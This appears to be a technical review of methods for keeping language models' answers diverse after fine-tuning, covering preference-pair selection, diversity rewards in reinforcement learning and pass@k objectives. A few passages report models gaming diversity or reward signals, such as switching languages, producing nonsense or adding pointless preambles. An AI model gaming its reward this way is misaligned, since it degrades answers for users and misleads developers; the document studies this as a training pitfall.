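SPL gained almost ten points on hard problems with 128 attempts, but did worse everywhere else. Its average success on a single attempt at those hard problems fell slightly, but its successes were spread over more of them, which raises pass@k even when average accuracy doesn't improve.

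Part of the gain doesn't require retraining. DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1% of the hard GSM8K problems. When both models sampled with min-p, a filter that adapts to the model's confidence, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard problems from the MATH set of competition questions.

The third test was calibration, meaning whether answers that a model gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was after SFT. SPL models with higher global temperatures were better calibrated than the SFT model, with accuracy similar to DPO's. This improvement is real, but it is a weak argument for SPL because global temperature and ordinary temperature are the same operation when the answer is a single token. A developer could get much of the benefit by adjusting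 the sampler.

SPL serves different aims depending on λ. When λ is above β, SPL makes the probabilities of equally good answers more even than they were in the reference model. At λ = 2β, for example, odds of 16 to 1 become 4 to 1. This suits a user who wants more variety among good answers, but it evens out the probabilities too much if the aim is to recover an earlier distribution. At λ = 1 and with a weak pull from the reference, SPL should reproduce a population's split of opinion, though the support for this comes mainly from the proof. On the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 60 political statements, the SPL model's stances varied more than the DPO model's, but the experiment did not compare them with the views of any actual population.

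### Choosing the rare winner

Ordinary DPO pipelines often build their own pairs. They sample several answers, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only this selection. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers to the prompt from the model.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
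3. Put answers near the top score in a chosen set and answers near the bottom score in a rejected set. A threshold ρ fixes the width of each band as a share of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Take the rarest answer in the chosen set as the winner and the commonest answer in the rejected set as the loser.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the prompt asks for a profession for the hero of a mystery novel, and the pool contains six answers:

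| Answer | Reward | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Detective | 0.90 | 40% |
| Journalist | 0.85 | 25% |
| Cartographer | 0.80 | 4% |
| Teacher | 0.45 | 15% |
| Businessman | 0.20 | 12% |
| Xylophone | 0.10 | 1% |

Ordinary selection would train the model to prefer "detective" to "xylophone", which strengthens an answer it already gives too often. The scores span 0.80, so with ρ = 25% each band is 0.20 wide. The chosen set contains answers scoring 0.70 or more, and the rejected set contains those scoring 0.30 or less. DivPO trains the model to prefer "cartographer", the rarest answer in the chosen set, to "businessman", the most common in the rejected set. With ρ = 50%, the bands meet in the middle and "teacher" becomes the rejected answer, so the method penalizes a mediocre answer for being common. With ρ = 0, DivPO reduces to ordinary DPO.

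"Xylophone" is the only invalid answer in the pool, but it isn't the rejected answer in either case. DivPO rejects common weak answers, so it does little to train the model directly against rare bad ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of rarity. An answer could be rare because the model gave it a low probability, because its words seldom appeared in the pool, or because another language model judged it the most unusual. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the first task was to generate a random persona with a first name, a city and an occupation. They measured diversity as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three fields. The original model scored 24.1%, and more than a tenth of its personas were named Astrid. When the model trained on samples it generated during training, ordinary DPO cut the score to 8.5%, while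 DivPO raised it to 54.1%. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, rated the outputs of the DPO and DivPO models about equally.

The gain is very large, but training and testing used the same single prompt. The result shows that DivPO can diversify the answers to a prompt the developer knows in advance.

The second task asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title, and used different titles for training and testing. An early version of the paper reports that DivPO with ρ = 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO and had a 6.4% lower reward. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, while 16 from the DivPO model contained 58. Both sets had the same average reward.

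Much less of the variety carried over to longer text. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write paragraph-long stories from the keywords. Stories based on DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their reward was 2% lower. With ρ = 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and a 7% lower reward.

A later comparison, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), tested DivPO on broader tasks by using it to retrain Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason before answering or reply at once. On open-ended chat prompts, semantic diversity rose from 0.13 to 0.27 without reasoning, and from 0.14 to 0.20 with it. The effect on general ability was mixed. Without reasoning, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.2%, but two multiple-choice tests account for the whole rise, and the GSM8K score fell by four points. With reasoning, the average fell from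 75.8% to 71.7%.

The paper uses DivPO as a baseline for its own competing method, which rewards variety during online training. The comparison is therefore unlikely to favor DivPO, which makes DivPO's diversity gain fairly credible. Its loss of ability is less certain, because more careful tuning might have reduced it.

DivPO aims to increase variety among good answers. Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have similar probabilities, which would erase differences that the base model had learned from real text. Unlike SPL, DivPO has no formula for the model that training should produce, so a developer tries several values of ρ and measures the results.

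Preference pairs selected for variety still need a winner and a loser. Some versions of DPO let two similarly good answers tie, as *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) explains. To preserve variety in agents, which take many steps to finish a task, the paper trains them to keep several successful paths from the same point.

### Weighting pairs by how unusual the winner is

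While DivPO discards most of the pool, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the pairs and multiply each one's DPO loss by a weight that increases with how unusual the preferred answer is. They embed all the answers to a prompt and compute each answer's average distance from the others. They then rescale these distances into weights, so that the smallest is 0 and the total equals the number of answers.

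Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Their weights are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair won by the most unusual story counts four times as much as a pair won by either of the middle two, and a pair won by the most typical story doesn't count. The distance can be in meaning, style, or both. Chung and colleagues applied the same weights to ORPO, which trains a model to imitate the winner and prefer it over the loser, without needing a reference model.

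The training data came from a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. It had about 96,000 prompts and 421,000 stories, with upvotes as the measure of quality. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. Two stories are always equally far from each other, so for these prompts both get a weight of 1 and the method is the same as plain DPO, so all the extra variety must come from prompts with three or more stories.

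Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained from their base models, and four stories were sampled for each of 1,000 test prompts. The best model was Llama trained with weighted DPO and both kinds of distance. Its stories varied in meaning almost as much as the human stories, and their predicted quality was only slightly below that of GPT-4o's.

Five human judges, all among the paper's authors, then compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written which set. They read summaries instead of the full texts. They found the weighted model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and thought it contained the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. The comparison with plain DPO is a fairer test of the weighting because both models had the same training data. The judges found the weighted set more diverse in 62% of these comparisons and the plain set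 more diverse in 26%, though they agreed with one another only weakly. The difference in quality, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant.

Plain DPO on the Reddit data also produced more varied stories than GPT-4o and the other commercial models. Much of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore probably came from training on several human answers to the same prompt, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. This agrees with evidence from Olmo 3 that the choice of SFT data can lower diversity or restore some of it.

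Weighted DPO produced lower-quality stories when the training data was capped at four stories per prompt. The suspected cause was the zero weights, since a larger share of pairs in a small group has a winner with zero weight. Raising every weight below 0.1 to 0.1 restored quality to the level of plain DPO but lost some of the added diversity. Training on higher-quality winners also restored quality. In comparisons with a limited number of stories per prompt, weighted DPO was more diverse than DivPO, while DivPO usually had slightly higher predicted quality.

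The method suits the goal of more variety among good answers. The average distance between its stories is close to that between human stories, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to match a human distribution, but the model could reach the same average with a different mix of plots.

### The bias toward short answers

Selecting for diversity also favors anything else that raises the diversity score, including brevity. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) applied DivPO's selection to five-sentence stories, using entropy to measure diversity. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to write less. In this data, entropy and the ArmoRM quality score both tended to be higher for shorter texts. The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this, because each persona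 had three fields and each keyword list had five words.

The alternative, Diverse-NS, makes pairs of nearly equal length. The model first writes a story containing three given words, then redrafts it under instructions to avoid repetition. The redraft becomes the winner and the original becomes the loser, but only if the pair passes four checks:

1. The redraft's quality is at least the median for all the originals.
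2. Its quality is higher than that of its own original.
3. It is more diverse than its original.
4. The two differ in length by no more than five words.

Deshpande and colleagues generated 200,000 pairs from each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and kept the 3,000 with the largest gains in entropy. The preferred responses were now only 1.4 words shorter than the rejected ones on average. Training took less than three hours on one graphics card.

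Diverse-NS raised the number of distinct cities in 100 Llama personas from 33 to 42, and distinct occupations from 41 to 49. DivPO, trained on the same number of pairs, lowered both slightly. The ArmoRM score for Llama's stories fell by about 3% with Diverse-NS and rose by 3% with DivPO. For OLMo-2-7B, Diverse-NS raised story quality by 2% and distinct occupations from 52 to 61, but distinct cities fell from 31 to 27. Training the 13B OLMo-2 model on pairs written by the 7B model also increased most kinds of variety, so using a smaller model could reduce the compute needed to produce training data.

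The persona results are better evidence of output diversity than the story results, because they come from comparing separate answers to the same prompt. The main diversity score for stories measures how far apart in meaning the words are within a single story, so it can rise even if the model writes the same wide-ranging story every time. The human evaluation had the same limitation, because four annotators compared one story from each model and picked the more diverse one. They favoured Diverse-NS over DivPO in 52% to 73% of pairs, but two of the annotators worked on the study, and the researchers had chosen pairs that were as dissimilar as possible.

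Although the winners and losers were about equally long, the trained models wrote longer stories than before, and the story score tends to be higher for long texts. Deshpande and colleagues therefore also ranked each story's vocabulary only against stories of the same length. By this measure, Diverse-NS still improved most of OLMo-2-7B's lexical scores. The measure is a good check on variety of wording, but not of meaning. Like DivPO, Diverse-NS is meant to increase variety among good answers and has no target distribution.

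### Variety that the scores miss

The methods that select or weight pairs depend on how they measure difference. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of stories that word counts and embeddings can easily miss, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Models still converged on a few arcs and openings after training with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward signal. For example, if raters slightly favour stories that end in hope, a method that rewards unusual vocabulary could produce stories about a cartographer, a lighthouse keeper and a beekeeper that all end in hope.

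## Can a model be rewarded or labelled for variety directly?

Preference training can only teach a model that one answer is better than another, but reinforcement learning can reward variety more directly. It can sample several answers to a prompt, score each by how much it differs from the rest, and include that score in the reward. However, nonsense can also score highly because it differs from other answers. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a diversity reward alone reached a semantic diversity of 0.99 on open-ended chat prompts, up from 0.13. When given the kind of prompt it had trained on, it averaged 11% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original model.

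Models also learn less obvious shortcuts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct maths solutions for using four-word sequences that appeared in no other solution. The model often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. It solved slightly fewer problems on a single attempt than a model trained without a diversity reward (22.5% against 23.4%). So a workable method has to deny the reward to bad answers and measure the right kind of difference.

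### Multiplying quality by diversity

DARLING, the main method of Li and colleagues, measures differences in meaning. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In DARLING, a classifier labels each pair of answers in the group as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers labelled different from it.

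Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and two count as the same joke because both play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. Each joke's reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. In maths, where quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer gets no reward however unusual it is.

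The chat classifier was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had marked as equivalent or different. It matched the human label on 78% of 100 new pairs, more than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. For maths, Llama-3.3-70B labelled pairs of solutions by whether they used different strategies, and the classifier matched those labels 89% of the time.

The table shows results for two Llama models after training on 10,000 chat prompts. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the number of distinct answers comes from NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended questions.

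| Training | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING kept the 8B model's variety and increased the 70B model's. Part of the quality gain comes from a separate change. GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences, and DARLING omits this step. Omitting it from plain GRPO raised the 8B win rate to 52.6%, more than half of DARLING's improvement, but raised the number of distinct answers only to 2.28, so the variety depends on the diversity reward. It is less clear whether another measure would show as much variety, because NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's.

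In one example, a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but as a side effect it added one to three sentences of justification each time.

In maths, DARLING improved both accuracy and coverage. Across four competitions, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after plain GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%.

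### Maximising entropy under a quality constraint

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* avoids having to compare answers. Its method, QEMPO, looks for the most spread-out distribution that is still good enough:

maximise H(π) subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ R

R is the average reward that the usual KL-penalised objective would reach at its optimum. That optimum meets the constraint, so the QEMPO solution must have at least as much entropy. With λ as the entropy weight, the solution is:

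π*(y | x) ∝ exp(r(x, y)/λ)

This is the Soft Preference Learning (SPL) formula with β set to zero. A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the distance from the reference model, and its solution has the same form as SPL's with β above zero. The main difference in theory is that a quality constraint would determine λ, whereas SPL's developers choose it. In the preference-training experiments, however, the QEMPO team also chose the weights by hand.

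Without a reference model, two answers with equal rewards become equally likely, even if one is gibberish that the reward model has scored too highly. The constraint also applies only to the average reward, so it allows some bad answers if the others score high enough to offset them.

The team ran into this kind of problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with reinforcement learning. Entropy rose too far and the reward dropped sharply. They argue that when an answer was wrong and earned nothing, the model could still improve its objective by spreading its probability more widely. Applying the entropy term only to correct answers stabilised training.

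QEMPO improved diversity modestly. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher than standard preference training on an average of lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity, scored out of 100. Quality, as scored by GPT-4o, was equal or slightly better. SPL's outputs were more diverse than QEMPO's on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B its quality score fell to 6.71 out of 10, compared with 7.84 for QEMPO. Since the two methods have such similar optima, the settings probably explain much of the gap.

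### Numbered roles and a quality gate

MODA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, sets a separate quality threshold for each prompt. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them.
2. The threshold is the lowest of the five scores, plus a fraction of the gap between the mean and the highest.
3. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under the system prompts "You are role 1" to "You are role 6".
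4. An answer that reaches the threshold earns a diversity reward, based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five.
5. Every answer also earns a small quality reward, which is negative below the threshold, and incurs penalties for excessive length, the wrong language or a leaked role label.
6. GRPO updates the model, which shares one set of weights across all six roles.

This simplified example uses four answers to a request for a gardener's present. Suppose the original model's five scores have a minimum of 2, a mean of 4 and a maximum of 6. With a fraction of one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3. The quality reward is tanh((score − 3)/2), which lies between −1 and 1, and the diversity reward has a weight of 100, as in MODA.

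| Answer | Score | Distance to nearest answer | Reward with gate | Reward without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning shears | 5 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Secateurs | 5 | 0.05 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Rain gauge | 4 | 0.25 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| "Lamp verb seventeen" | 1 | 0.45 | −0.8 | 44.2 |

With the gate, the average reward is 9.1, so GRPO makes only the rain gauge more likely. Without it, the average is 20.3, and GRPO reinforces the nonsense answer most. The two answers that name the same tool have the best quality scores but earn below-average rewards in both cases, so quality above the threshold hardly affects the reward.

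With the raw scores as quality, DARLING's multiplication would give milder rewards of 3.3, 3.3, 4.0 and 1.0, so the nonsense would come last without any threshold.

Removing the gate while keeping the weight at 100 cut accuracy under the role prompts from 72% to 5%. The roles themselves matter less. A model trained with "You are Role 1" for every answer reached a semantic diversity of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for six roles and 0.132 for the original model. The roles are still useful because a user can leave them out to get an ordinary answer.

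In the longer main runs without reasoning, MODA reached a diversity of 0.48 on open-ended chat, compared with 0.27 for DivPO, and its benchmark average rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, account for most of that rise. The team measured diversity with the roles and accuracy without them, so the two results come from different modes. On a task that asks for ideas for future scientific papers, diversity rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. With reasoning, diversity on NoveltyBench tripled to 0.80, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

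The diversity gain reported in *Forty Shades of Blue* depends heavily on the version and the test. The ICML 2026 abstract reports 29%, while the September version reports 265% on one set of prompts. Some of the variety is also shallower than it looks. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

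### Labelling what an answer is about

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, use labels instead of a reward. They divide writing an answer into two steps: choosing what it will be about, z, and then writing it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

SFT should improve Q, the writing, but a narrow set of examples also narrows R, the choice of content. Annotation-anchored training tries to keep the base model's R:

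1. **Label the pretraining text.** A language model, Qwen3-30B, reads each passage and writes short tags for features such as its topic, location, people and events.
2. **Pretrain on tags and text together.** Each passage follows its tags, so the model learns to predict suitable tags from the preceding text and then to write text that fits them.
3. **Fine-tune only the writing.** The same labelling model tags every SFT answer. The new model sees the prompt, the tags and the answer, but the loss counts only the answer, so SFT doesn't directly teach it which tags to choose. (In 0.3% of examples the loss also covers the tag names, but not their values, to keep the format stable.)
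4. **Sample tags first.** Given a new prompt, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. The user sees only the answer.

A story might begin with the tags "location: Baghdad" and "entity: Mir Hussein", and another call would draw different ones. The variety comes from ordinary sampling of the tags.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They measured story diversity by having a language model label eight features of each story, such as genre and setting, and averaging the entropy of the labels. At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56, ordinary SFT 6.88 and the anchored model 8.30. Anchoring therefore closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model at that size, compared with about 73% for the smallest model and 56% for the middle one. The anchored model averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine reasoning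 and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT.

Both steps were necessary. Without the annotated pretraining, or when the finished model answered without writing tags, diversity stayed close to that of ordinary SFT. Another experiment varied the number of topics in the fine-tuning stories from 5 to 48. The variety of the ordinary SFT models' output closely followed that of the data, while the anchored models' variety depended on it much less. Some dependence is unsurprising, because the same weights produce both tags and answers, so training on the answers can still shift the tags.

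This method comes closest of those here to recovering the base model's own distribution, at least for the features that the tags describe. It is also the hardest to adopt. Adding it to an existing model requires further pretraining, and labelling the corpus took about three days on eight H100 graphics cards, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. The labels can be reused for models of any size.

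### Changing the SFT loss

Keeping the SFT data and changing the loss takes fewer resources. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the next token in the example. It keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so training keeps lowering the probability of every alternative, including good ones.

*TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) turns scores into probabilities with one rule, sparsemax, during training and the ordinary rule, softmax, during sampling. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Once the correct token leads all others by at least 1, sparsemax gives it a probability of 1, and this part of the loss no longer widens the lead. Under softmax, a lead of 1 means odds of only 2.7 to 1, so a close alternative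 still has a good chance of being sampled.

The same small lead over irrelevant tokens would not be enough. If 50,000 of them each trailed the correct token's logit by 1, together they would take almost all the probability. TS2 therefore adds a penalty on the total softmax probability of tokens to which sparsemax gives zero. This penalty partly conflicts with the sparsemax part of the loss. When sparsemax gives all the probability to the correct token, the penalty becomes ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by the penalty's weight, and starts to push down the good alternatives too.

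The combination worked better than either part alone. Without the penalty, diversity was very high but the win rate on chat prompts collapsed. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's semantic diversity rose from 10.0 to 12.8 on a 100-point scale, and its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. That win rate is based on the best of 32 answers, as chosen by a reward model, so it is a poor measure of a typical answer's quality.

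Xu and colleagues also report 88.9% accuracy across six benchmarks with 32 attempts per question, compared with 75.7% for GEM, an earlier SFT loss that preserves diversity. They take this as evidence that TS2 retains more knowledge. But five of the six tests are multiple choice, and if one correct attempt is enough, random guessing would get 99.99% of four-option questions right.

### What each method needs

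| Method | Source of quality | Source of variety | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Reward model or answer checker | Classifier for equivalent answers | Reinforcement learning |
| QEMPO | Preference pairs or answer checker | The model's own probabilities | Preference training or reinforcement learning |
| MODA | Reward model and five scored answers per prompt | Embedding model | Reinforcement learning |
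| Annotation anchoring | SFT examples | Tags on pretraining and SFT text | Pretraining and SFT |
| TS2 | SFT examples | Changed loss | SFT |

The methods that use a judge inherit its mistakes. MODA's reward model gives higher scores to long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to add pointless preambles when trained with MODA. Removing the preambles raised GLM-4-9B's NoveltyBench quality score from 2.7 to 3.3. TS2 and annotation anchoring avoid this risk, but their experiments stop at SFT, so it is unknown how much of the variety would survive preference training.

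Developers can also edit a finished model without further training. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) find the weights that are most active for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and scale those weights up. In a study with 720 human raters, six edited models gave answers that were on average 0.36 standard deviations more original when asked for new uses for everyday objects. The raters also found the answers less useful.

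## What changes when reinforcement learning optimises pass@k?

Rewards for variety require a way to judge whether two answers differ. In maths and programming, a simpler option is to reward a model when at least one of several attempts is correct. Researchers took up this idea after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary RLVR improves a model's first attempt but can reduce the number of problems it solves when given hundreds of attempts.

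### Base models at large k

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six maths benchmarks, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results on programming and visual problems followed similar curves, although the starting models there had already had some post-training. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

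RLVR can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second, so average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%. Pass@256 therefore depends on very small probabilities, which have little effect on measured semantic diversity. This may be why Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity while other RLVR models lost coverage.

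Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the result. When they raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

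Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) didn't help either. It left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising if the penalty protects variety, but it is a single comparison at one very small β. Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k above the base model's at every k. SFT often makes answers more alike, but it can still increase the number of problems a model can solve.

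Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR methods of the time made a base model's existing solutions easier to find but added no fundamentally new ones. The results in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) are consistent with the first part of that conclusion. Its variant of GRPO raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2.

### Is the loss a limit or a side effect?

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to the claim that a fall in pass@256 shows a model has learned nothing new. They don't dispute the fall itself.

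In their setup, the model answers each training problem eight times. If one of the eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts at that rate would all fail is about 10⁻¹⁵. If the true rate were only 1%, pass@256 would still be 92%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps moving probability towards the solutions the model already samples most. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this overtraining.

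In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 maths problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on it stopped solving a larger number of previously solvable problems.

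Those new successes are weak evidence on their own, because a base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time. The base model could probably have solved some of the "unsolvable" problems with more attempts. In a second, more convincing experiment, training only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes produced larger losses.

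*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the common argument that ordinary RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base model can solve, because a problem with no correct sample provides no solution to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum of training problems to get around this. In the experiment above, Chen, Zheng and colleagues got a model to learn something from such problems by penalising every wrong sample, which shifts probability to answers the model hasn't tried. Ordinary GRPO can't do this because it subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, so when all eight samples are wrong, the result is zero for each of them and the model learns nothing from the problem.

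I don't think Yue and colleagues' result shows a permanent limit on reinforcement learning, but the evidence against such a limit comes from one 7B model and one training set. The question is also open for agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes measuring agents by the number of interaction rounds as well as the number of attempts, because an agent with tools can gather information between steps.

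### How the objective weights problems

If a model solves a problem with probability p, then all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The pass@k objective is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its slope, the gain from a small increase in p, is

k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

The slope has this form because there are k attempts, and making one of them correct matters only if the other k − 1 all fail.

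Ordinary RLVR maximises p, the probability that a single attempt solves the problem, so the slope of its objective with respect to p is 1 for every problem. For pass@4, the slope is 3.9 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 1.7 at 25%, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Training on pass@4 therefore gives more weight than ordinary training to problems with a solve rate below about 37%. A larger k moves this break-even point towards harder problems, to about 26% for k = 8.

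### Closed-form advantages

GRPO turns rewards into advantages, the numbers that set how strongly training pushes each answer's probability up or down. An answer's ordinary advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, adapted this calculation to pass@k:

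1. Sample N answers to a problem and check each one.
2. Form groups of k answers. A group earns 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Calculate each group's advantage from the average and standard deviation of the group rewards.
4. Give each answer the average advantage of the groups it belongs to.

Drawing the groups at random adds noise, so they worked out the result for all possible groups at once. Let N⁻ be the number of wrong answers and R̄ the average group reward, which equals the standard pass@k estimate. The standard deviation of the group rewards is

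σ = √(R̄ · (1 − R̄))

A correct answer's groups always succeed, so its advantage is

A(correct) = (1 − R̄) / σ

A wrong answer's group fails only if the other k − 1 members are also wrong, which gives

A(wrong) = [1 − R̄ − C(N⁻ − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)] / σ

In the earlier pass@4 example, two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward over the 70 possible groups of four is R̄ = 0.786, so σ = 0.410. A correct answer's advantage is 0.214/0.410, or +0.52. For a wrong answer, 10 of the 35 ways to choose the other three answers in its group include no correct answer, so its advantage is (0.214 − 0.286)/0.410, or −0.17. Ordinary GRPO gives a correct answer +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58.

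| Correct answers out of 8 | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, wrong | Pass@4, correct | Pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

When five or six of the eight answers are correct, at most three are wrong, so every group of four contains a correct one. All the groups therefore earn the same reward, which leaves no training signal. Ordinary GRPO still updates the model in both cases, and it penalises each remaining wrong answer more strongly as the number of correct answers rises.

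The pass@4 advantages are smaller in every row, but the reduction is smaller on hard problems, so the method shifts effort towards them. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a larger k slowed training, but a higher learning rate largely made up for it.

In each row, the advantages of correct and wrong answers shrink by the same factor (0.30 when two are correct). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) prove in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that this holds in general. The method is ordinary GRPO with each problem's advantages multiplied by a factor that depends only on how many answers were correct.

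### Pass@K Policy Optimization

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO; Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) starts from the gradient of pass@k itself and derives an unbiased estimator, one that averages to the true gradient over many batches. Chen, Qin and colleagues' estimator is biased because it divides by the standard deviation. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, it in effect maximises a score proportional to the arcsine of √pass@k, which rises and falls with pass@k but weights problems somewhat differently.

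In PKPO's basic form, a correct answer receives a reward of k/n, where n is the number of samples. A wrong answer receives k/n times the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other samples include a correct answer. Wrong answers are rewarded because they can belong to a group of k samples that includes a correct one. With two correct answers out of eight and k = 4, each correct answer receives 0.50 and each wrong answer receives 0.36.

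In their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis subtract a baseline that makes the rewards easier to interpret. Each answer's reward is then the average amount by which a group's best score would drop if that answer were removed. In the same example, a given correct answer is the only correct one in 20 of the 70 groups, so its reward is 20/70, or about 0.29. Wrong answers get a reward of zero because removing one never lowers a group's best score.

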